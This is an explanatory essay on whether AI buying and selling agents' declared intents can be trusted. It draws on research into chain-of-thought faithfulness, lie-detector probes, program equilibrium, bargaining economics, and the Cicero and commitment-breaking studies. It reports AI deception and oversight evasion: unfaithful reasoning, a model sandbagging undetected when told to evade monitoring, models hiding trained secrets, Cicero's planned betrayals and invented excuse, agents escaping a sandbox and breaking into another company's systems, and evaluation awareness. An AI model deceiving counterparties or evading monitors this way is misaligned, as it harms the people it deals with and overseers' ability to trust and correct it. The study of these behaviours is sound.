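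Masters and Sardina also proved that once an agent is close enough to its real destination, every route reveals it. A convoy has to arrive somewhere, but a price collector can stop writing at any point, which doesn't distinguish it from a genuine buyer that has found cheaper chairs. Until then, it can ask about stock and delivery as a buyer would. Behaviour is therefore better evidence when imitating an honest agent is expensive, for instance if the supplier asks for a deposit.

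### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. If a supplier wants to know whether a buying agent plans to order, and could read in its reasoning "we won't order, but they needn't know that", it would have an answer. But the text may not reflect what drove the model's behaviour.

Researchers call an agent's written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the agent reached its answer. This is separate from whether a declaration is faithful to what the principal wants. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, without bypassing it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways faithfulness can fail and a test for each.

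| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra computing steps, but the words don't describe what it computes | Remove or corrupt the words, and check whether the answer gets worse |
| Hidden encoding | The choice of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning, and check whether the answer gets worse |

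The best-known results come from experiments with planted hints. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Emmons and colleagues then argued, also in 2025, that if a model can't follow a hint without working something out in writing, the hint has to appear in its reasoning. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

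In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. Each model answered 60 difficult science questions that it could normally get right. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the data around the question. A complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint.

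With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's excess fell to 5 points, and most models dropped close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but nearly always said so. The experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't work out the complex hints or chose not to follow them.

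Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often mentioned hints they could have followed silently, and that this habit depends on training. They tested successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. An early version often found the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was giving in. After a further stage of training, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to present the planted answer as its own conclusion.

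A monitor reading an agent's reasoning would have a better chance of catching an insincere declared intent when the deception is complicated. Claiming a limit of $5,000 when the real limit is $6,000 takes hardly any working out, so, like a simple hint, it may leave no trace in the reasoning. Telling three suppliers different stories and keeping them consistent takes much more.

Other tests also give mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes removing steps from the written reasoning of 16 models. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer, but in OpenAI's o4-mini, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. Some of the tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, require little reasoning. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility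 is Not Interpretability* (2026).

It may be harder to infer the most recent models' aims from their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. Telling the model about a monitor can also make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden encoding, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, finding no bad intentions in a model's recorded reasoning is weaker evidence that its intentions are good than it was a year ago.

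### Lie detectors inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and transforms them layer by layer. A probe is a small program that learns to classify these numbers. To build a lie detector, researchers collect honest and dishonest replies, record the model's activations for each, and train the probe to tell them apart. They often report the probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

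In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four models with downloadable weights, which had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. With full access to the activations and all the training data, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on this kind of lie. On kinds they hadn't been trained on, the average was 0.67. For one of these kinds, in which a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47.

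More training data tended to make the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Three of its five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar deception, but the best score on unfamiliar deception was 0.722.

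A probe can even give the reverse of the right answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which further training of four models, though not meant to fool the probes, lowered the probes' average score on unfamiliar material to 0.376. But probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 in cases where probes trained only on compliant ones scored near zero. The information was still in the model, and the narrowly trained probes misread it.

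The closest work to a test of declared intent is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Many models in earlier tests may not have been lying in this sense, because they may have learned to repeat a falsehood without believing it to be false. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something about themselves and checked their reasoning for signs that they knew what they were hiding. One model assumed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

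They compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. These are the medians for lies that a prompt called for and lies that came from training:

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
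| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning along with the reply, scored 0.82 on trained lies. That score overstates its performance, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models, but nobody has shown that this holds for trained lies.

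The supplier began with a 10% suspicion. If a detector with such scores catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest replies, then by Bayes' rule an alarm raises that suspicion to only 17%. An earlier study of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of prompted lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how that study set its threshold, and the corrected share of lies caught is 73%. With that rate and 1% false alarms, an alarm would raise the suspicion to 89%, but only for the kind of lie the probe can detect.

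A lie detector also doesn't identify the agent's real aim. It might flag "we seek 40 chairs" as false without showing whether the agent wants 30 chairs, prices or stock information. Researchers can sometimes find the real aim. In a 2025 exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it messages did not.

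### When others can inspect the software

These methods challenge Singh's premise that an agent's intentions are not public facts. The premise is weakest for short, conventional programs. Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the standard definition of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

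Suppose a buyer and a supplier would both do better if both stated their true limits than if both lied, but each gains by lying whatever the other does. Both submit the same program, which handles either role: "State the true limit if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise state a false one." Two copies of this program both state the true limits. A player that switches to a different program is given a false limit, so neither has a reason to switch. The text of the programs determines what they will declare, so nobody needs to establish what they believe.

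Requiring two programs to have identical text is brittle, since one extra space would end the cooperation. Programs can instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this faces serious practical obstacles and proposes having language models interpret the code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, though that may not be enough when the code's author wants to fool the model.

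The ordinary code of a language-model agent reveals much less, because the agent's aim depends on the prompt and the weights. The prompt may be the most useful thing to inspect, because an instruction to claim a limit of $5,000 can be read without a probe. But an aim can also come from training and not appear in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues' 13 models kept their secrets without any instruction in the prompt to do so.

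Someone with a copy of the whole agent could also run the causal test of intention by checking whether it still asks for prices when the firm already has its 40 chairs. But the agent might recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of evaluations.

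So a language model's aims are partly open to an inspector who has enough access. In a sale between strangers, few people do.

| Party | Agent's behaviour | Prompt | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own dealings with the agent | No | No | No |
| Firm that owns the agent | Everything it logs | Yes, if it wrote the prompt | Often a summary at most, if a developer hosts the model | Only if it runs the model itself |
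| Developer hosting the model | Whatever passes through its service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

Downloadable weights help the supplier only a little. The supplier could study the same model on its own computers, but it wouldn't have the agent's prompt and couldn't be sure that the agent was running those weights.

Developers have reasons to limit access to their models' raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. They recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a risk assessment in early 2026.

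Outsiders may get only limited access to an agent even after a serious incident, and a furniture supplier with doubts about a $6,000 order can expect far less. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

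The supplier could ask the developer of the buyer's agent to run a probe and sign the result. But it would then have to trust a company whose customer is the buyer, and the probe would have to detect lies about an agent's own aims, which today's probes are worst at detecting. By contrast, the firm that owns the agent can read its prompt, log every message, and choose a model that it can run and test itself. These methods are therefore more useful to a firm checking whether its own agent is pursuing the order than to a supplier checking whether the order is real.

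## When an agent has reason to declare its intent truthfully

A supplier that can't inspect a buying agent can still consider whether the agent would gain by lying. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s. Their results concern any party that pursues its own advantage, so they apply to software to the extent that it does too.

### What costless messages can convey

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send and binds nobody. Most declared intents are cheap talk, since a buying agent can tell a hundred suppliers that it seeks 40 chairs by Friday and then order from none of them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be useful, because a misinformed listener often does something that hurts the speaker too. If the buying agent gave a false address, the chairs would go to the wrong building. It has no reason to lie about the address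 or the fire rating it needs, so the supplier can believe it about both.

At the other extreme, Farrell and Rabin describe an applicant who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability even if she lacked it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case where two sides' interests partly align. A sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver's response affects them both. If the sender would like the receiver to believe a somewhat different number, it can credibly report only which of several ranges the true number lies in. The further their interests diverge, the less a message can convey, until it conveys nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof and confirmed that equilibria of this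 kind exist.

Suppose the firm will need its chairs sometime in the next 20 days, and the supplier considers every moment equally likely. The supplier wants to deliver exactly when the firm needs them, but the firm wants them two days earlier. For both, a miss in either direction is equally bad, and a bigger miss is worse. If the supplier believed any exact date the firm's agent gave, the agent would always name one two days too early. If the supplier corrected for that, the agent would exaggerate more.

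An agent can still have reason to be truthful when it has only two vague messages to choose from. Suppose it says "soon" if the firm needs the chairs within 14 days and "later" otherwise, and the supplier delivers in the middle of the range, on day 7 or day 17. A firm that needs chairs on day 15 would like them on day 13. Its agent could exaggerate only by saying "soon", which would bring the chairs on day 7. Day 17 is closer to day 13, so the agent truthfully says "later".

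| How much earlier the firm wants the chairs | Most messages that can differ in meaning |
|---|---|
| Not at all | No limit; the agent can state the exact time |
| Half a day | 4 |
| 1 day | 3 |
| 2 days | 2 |
| 5 days or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

These are upper limits, because there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd when the two share a language and have no reason to lie.

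Cheap talk can even reveal something about prices. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. The round number seems to signal that the seller would accept less to sell sooner, which a patient seller has no reason to do.

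### Announcing a plan

An announcement about what the speaker will do raises a further problem, because the speaker can still change its mind. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests:

- An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker really means to carry it out.

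"I'm off to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Robert Aumann, 1990) describes a game in which a statement of intent passes only one of them. To illustrate, company A makes chair frames and company B makes seats. Each can reserve a production line for a joint order (cooperate) or make its usual products (play safe). The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

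| | B cooperates | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Agent A announces, "I will cooperate." If B believes this, B will cooperate too, because it gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by playing safe. A then has the same payoffs, so it wants to keep its word, which makes the announcement self-committing.

Suppose A has already decided to play safe. It gets 8 if B cooperates and 7 if B doesn't, so it still wants B to believe the announcement. A would make the announcement whatever it planned, so the announcement is not self-signaling. Believing it is also risky. If B thinks A will cooperate with probability p, B gets 9p on average by cooperating and 7 + p by playing safe, so B should cooperate only if p is above 7/8.

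Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate conveys no information here. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, using Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten in one version of the game. Both players cooperated in 86% of cases when one could send a message before either acted, compared with 17% without messages. Messages helped much less when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, most senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

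*When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing?* (2001) reports results closer to Aumann's view. By Charness's account, players in that experiment announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% when they couldn't communicate. So people get some information from announcements that aren't self-signaling, but the amount varies a great deal with the set-up. The theory doesn't guarantee that announcements by software agents will be as informative.

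The declaration "We seek 40 chairs by Friday" has the same weakness as A's announcement. A genuine buyer will want to accept a good offer, but an agent collecting prices for a competitor would want the supplier to believe the declaration just as much as a genuine buyer would.

### Misstating a price limit

The buyer's true limit is $150 a chair, and the supplier's is $110. Suppose both declare a limit to a program that matches intents and sets the price halfway between the two. If both are honest, the price is $130. If the buyer declares $120 instead, the price falls to $115 and the buyer saves $600 on 40 chairs. But the supplier's true limit might be $125, and then the lie would prevent a sale worth $1,000 to the two sides together.

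| Supplier's true limit | Buyer declares $150 | Buyer declares $125 | Buyer declares $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | Price $130; buyer gains $800 | Price $117.50; buyer gains $1,300 | Price $115; buyer gains $1,400 |
| $125 | Price $137.50; buyer gains $500 | Price $125; buyer gains $1,000 | No sale |

Declaring $120 is better on average than declaring the true limit if the buyer thinks there is more than a 45% chance that the supplier's limit is $110. Declaring $125 is better than the true limit in both rows. The agent usually knows less than this about the supplier, so each dollar it takes off its declared limit saves money on some sales and loses other sales.

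The supplier has the mirror-image temptation. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, describe an equilibrium of this game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found. If each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200, and independent of the other's, neither side can do better than this, given what the other does:

```
buyer declares     2/3 × true limit + $41.67
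supplier declares  2/3 × true limit + $58.33
```

A buyer with a limit of $150 declares $141.67, and a supplier with a limit of $130 declares $145, so they don't trade, although a sale would have been worth $800 to them. A sale happens only if the buyer's true limit is at least $25 above the supplier's. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for about 16% of the possible gains.

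### Letting a mediator do the shading

A different rule could remove the reason to lie without changing any outcome. A mediator asks both sides for their true limits in confidence. It promises to arrange a sale only if the limits are at least $25 apart, at a price equal to one third of their sum, plus $50. With limits of $150 and $110, the price is $136.67, the same as if the two had shaded their own declarations. Neither side can gain by lying to the mediator. If one could, it could also have gained by shading differently in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that the original game was in equilibrium.

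The argument works for any bargaining procedure. For each equilibrium of the procedure, some rule produces the same outcomes with everyone telling the truth. Economists call this the revelation principle. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, sets out the conditions. The participants communicate separately and confidentially with a trustworthy mediator that follows its announced rule. Honesty is then each participant's best policy if it expects the others to be honest. The mediator must also know roughly how likely different limits are, because the $25 gap was right only for limits spread evenly from $100 to $200.

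Confidentiality matters a great deal for declared intents because agents may send them directly to one another. Myerson describes a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium as long as neither trader sees the other's report. If the seller first learns that the buyer values the object highly, the seller earns $50 by being honest and about $67 on average by lying. Under the halfway rule, a supplier that has already read "$150" can declare a minimum of $149 and keep nearly all the gain.

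Under the principle, keeping agents truthful still means losing some sales, because the mediator has to apply the $25 gap even when it can see that both sides would benefit.

### Why some worthwhile sales must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid this waste. They proved that no rule can do all of the following:

- make honesty each side's best policy when it expects the other to be honest
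- let each side, knowing its own limit, expect not to lose by taking part
- work without money from outside
- complete a sale whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the supplier's, and never otherwise

By the revelation principle, no form of haggling can do better, as long as both sides play equilibrium strategies and may refuse to take part.

A rule can satisfy every condition except the ban on outside money by charging the buyer the supplier's declared limit, $110, and paying the supplier the buyer's, $150. Neither side's declaration affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But someone else has to contribute the missing $40 a chair, or $1,600 for the order. With limits spread evenly from $100 to $200, the subsidy would average about $667 per encounter, including those that end without a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule meeting the other conditions can manage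 with a smaller average subsidy, and this one would equal the average gain from all the worthwhile sales.

The theorem assumes one buyer, one seller and a single indivisible object, such as a lot of exactly 40 chairs. Each side's limit must be private and independent of the other's, and both sides must care only about their average gain, not risk. Each limit can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges must overlap.

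Relaxing these assumptions can change the result. If every supplier's limit is below $125 and every buyer's is above $140, a fixed price of $130 completes every sale and nobody needs to declare anything. In another exception, from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to research reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*.

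Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which human bargainers who could talk exceeded the theorem's upper bound on gains, apparently because some told the truth against their own interest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, in which each side had a secret price limit. When a worthwhile deal existed, the models completed it 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some worthwhile deals must fail.

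Candour didn't benefit the agents in those negotiations. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then made concessions, and took 77% of the available gain. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, which revealed what it would pay. It kept 24% of the gain and completed the fewest deals. The researchers' prompt had advised all the models to open aggressively, so the results show how well they followed that advice more than what they would do unprompted.

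### Rules under which truth pays

A posted price is the simplest rule that rewards honesty. If a marketplace fixes the price at $150, each side only has to say whether it accepts, and lying can't improve the terms. But this prevents some worthwhile trades, because the price is too high for some buyers and too low for some suppliers. With limits spread evenly from $100 to $200, a posted price of $150 captures 75% of the possible gains, while the halfway rule captures about 84% even though both sides misstate their limits. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains if the median supplier's cost is below the median buyer's value.

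With several suppliers, the firm can hold an auction in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose three suppliers have limits of $110, $125 and $135. If all three bid their limits, the first wins and receives $125 a chair. It would receive the same price if it bid $120, and would lose the order if it bid $130. Bidding its true limit is its best strategy whatever the others bid. But the suppliers can still collude. If the second supplier agrees to stay out, the first receives $135 a chair, and the two can share the extra $400.

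Agents may also fail to notice that honesty is safe. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a small experiment on such an auction, in which one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials and another did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. People also deviate from the truth under such rules, according to *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which studies whether clearer instructions and simpler formats lead language models to play honestly.

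A broker can give both sides reason to declare their limits truthfully without an auction, but it may take a large cut. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable rule for a broker through whom all trade must pass. The broker offers the supplier $50 less than the buyer's declared limit and asks the buyer for $50 more than the supplier's. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both can report truthfully. But a sale happens only when the limits are at least $50 apart, so the firm, with a limit of $150, would get no chairs from a supplier whose limit is $110.

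### Deposits and penalties

A deposit can make an announcement more than cheap talk. In Aumann's game, suppose A loses a deposit of 2 if it announces cooperation and then plays safe. Even if B believes the announcement, A ends up with only 6. If both would have played safe without the announcement, A would have got 7 by saying nothing. In that case, an agent that plans to play safe has no reason to announce cooperation, so the announcement becomes informative.

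This requires someone who can see what A did. A marketplace can check whether a buyer accepted an offer that met its declared terms, but it can't check whether the buyer would have paid $150. The closest it can get to evidence is seeing an agent break its own declared limit, such as when a supplier declares a minimum of $125 and later sells at $120. Punishing that would mostly teach suppliers to stick to false minimums even when doing so loses them the sale.

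The size of the penalty is another difficulty. If a lie saves $600 and has a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $6,000 to deter it, which is the firm's entire budget for the chairs. An agent also can't lose more than it or its principal has put up. In an example from Myerson, a manager runs a project that costs 100 and can secretly gain 30 by running it badly. Unless the manager puts up at least 40, outside investors can't expect any profit. Small penalties may change little. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a penalty for misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that as the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

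### Reputation

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other without a deposit. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. A partner that slacks while the other works gets 8. Suppose each partner works hard until the other slacks, then never works hard again. Slacking gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. If each round has a probability w of being followed by another, the expected future loss is w / (1 − w), so working hard is at least as good as slacking when w is at least one half.

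Proposing such an arrangement is still not self-signaling because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a firm planning to cheat would also like its partner to cooperate in the first round. Reputation also depends on agents keeping a recognisable identity. A principal that can replace a distrusted agent with a new one under another name loses little, unless the reputation attaches to the principal.

For price limits, reputation may reward firmness rather than truthfulness. Buyers never see a supplier's true minimum, only whether it accepts less than the minimum it declared. A supplier that declares $125 and always refuses less will gain a reputation for firmness, which is useful even if its true minimum is lower.

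### Programs that read each other

Agents that submit readable programs can each make a promise conditional on the other's promise. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and this program also works in Aumann's game. Two copies earn 9 each, while a player that submits anything else gets at most 7 because its opponent plays safe.

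Tennenholtz's setting has a shared computer that runs the programs, lets each compare its text with the other's, and accepts only programs that are sure to stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids depending on identical text by studying programs that run each other, so that two programs that act alike are treated alike. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of this program cooperate if they search long enough for a proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. But the same work calls full transparency a strong assumption, because outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

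Readable commitments don't ensure a fair deal either. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible result that leaves each player at least as well off as if the others did their worst to it. For the chairs, that includes both $111 and $149. The suppliers could also use such programs against the firm. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that promises to match competitors' prices, an everyday kind of conditional commitment, can lead every seller to charge the monopoly price.

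Private limits are harder still. Cooperating may require the other side's private information, so *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies programs that reveal it only under certain conditions. A buying agent could disclose its limit only to a supplier's program bound to split the gain equally. That would protect an honest buyer with a $150 limit from a supplier that would otherwise charge the full $150. But the buyer's firm could still write a false limit of $120 into its agent's program, and the supplier couldn't detect the lie from the code.

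## Whether language-model agents do what they announce

A listener can soon check whether an agent did what it announced, whereas a false price limit can stay hidden for good. If a buying agent tells a supplier "we will order on Tuesday" and no order arrives, the supplier knows by Wednesday. Several research teams have compared what agents announce with what they then do. Mismatches are fairly easy to count but harder to explain, because the agent may have lied, changed its mind or lacked the means to act, or the listener may have misread the announcement.

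### Cicero

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which it had built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each running a European power on the eve of the First World War, negotiate in private and then submit their moves. The rules don't require them to keep promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains that Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. It chose a set of moves first, and the language model then wrote messages to fit them. Playing France, for example, it might plan to send a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles, and its messages would reflect those moves.

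According to *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), Meta tried to make Cicero honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of its data and training it to send messages that matched the actions it expected to take. Meta called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise, so a change of mind can't explain this. In other games, it made agreements and later dropped them. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

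These cases suggest that tying messages to planned moves can keep a statement like "I'm moving to Portugal" honest. It does much less to ensure the honesty of a promise to help in case of an attack, an alliance that involves no particular move, or a story about a girlfriend.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its promises. They ran 24 games between Cicero and human players, used a program to extract the promised moves from the messages, and compared these with the moves players submitted.

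| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

These shares look small because many messages contain no promises. About half of the program's detections were also mistaken, and it missed about 29% of real cases. It couldn't detect betrayed alliances, the kind of case Park and colleagues stress. Within those limits, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. Players still suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, perhaps because they knew an AI was playing.

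Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though probably not through persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The best form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 extra territories, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

### When the plan changes after an honest message

Suppose Germany agrees with England to move its fleet to Sweden, and intends to do so. France then threatens Germany, which sends the fleet to Denmark instead and doesn't tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even if Germany didn't intend to deceive England, because the message changed what England believed and may have changed what England did.

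That standard seems too broad, because an honest forecast that turns out wrong also changes what the listener believes. Germany's message was sincere when it was sent, so it wasn't a lie. Germany deceived England only if it later had time to warn England but chose to stay silent and let England rely on the old plan. If Germany changed its plan in the last second before the deadline, it broke a commitment without deceiving anyone.

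Habitually changing moves after announcing them is harder to excuse. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so an agent can deceive without lying in any single message. An agent that recalculates its best move until the deadline, and gives its own promises no weight, can be sincere in every message and still routinely mislead its partners. Cicero's planned moves were less settled than an intention in Bratman's sense. When human players suggested a new move to Cicero, it adopted the move 8.6% of the time.

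A supplier's agent could work the same way, writing "we'll deliver on Friday" whenever delivery is currently scheduled for Friday. The buyer would take this forecast as a promise. The supplier could fix this by having the agent write "currently planned for Friday" or send a correction whenever the schedule changes.

### Announcements that researchers assigned

Cicero was a specialised system. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested general-purpose language models on six simple games where each player's payoff depends on every player's choice.

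| Game | Choice | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay at home | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or hold back | Everyone loses if nobody volunteers, but volunteers earn less than those they save |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large |
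| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half, and everyone shares it equally |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward, and effort is costly |

The researchers wrote the announcements themselves. In a prompt, they gave the model the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and then asked for its actual choice. They tested nine models in groups of three, four and five players, covering every possible combination of announcements. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%.

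Shi and colleagues then sorted the departures by who would benefit if everyone else did as announced. They also calculated how often models made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

| Type | The agent | The group | Frequency when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Is worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Is better off | 27.7% |
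| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Is no better off | 19.3% |

The classification shows why a single rate of "lying" is not very informative, since it would also count an agent that announces six hours of work and does eight. Some of the sabotage may have been failed gambles. An agent that announces it will volunteer and then does not gains if someone else steps in, but the classification counts this as sabotage when nobody else has announced that they will volunteer.

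The strongest objection to the study is that an assigned announcement isn't the model's own promise. The model didn't choose the words, had no prior intention that they could represent truly or falsely, and had no partner who relied on them. The prompt did tell it to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities, and argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. But a model could treat its own word as more binding, much as a person might feel free to ignore a promise somebody else made in their name.

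Some models appear to have ignored the line about their announcement. A player that ignored it would contradict its announcement half of the time in the three games with two choices and five times out of six in the three games with six choices, or 66.7% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini contradicted its announcements at exactly this rate at every group size. The overall rate was 56.6%, only about ten points lower.

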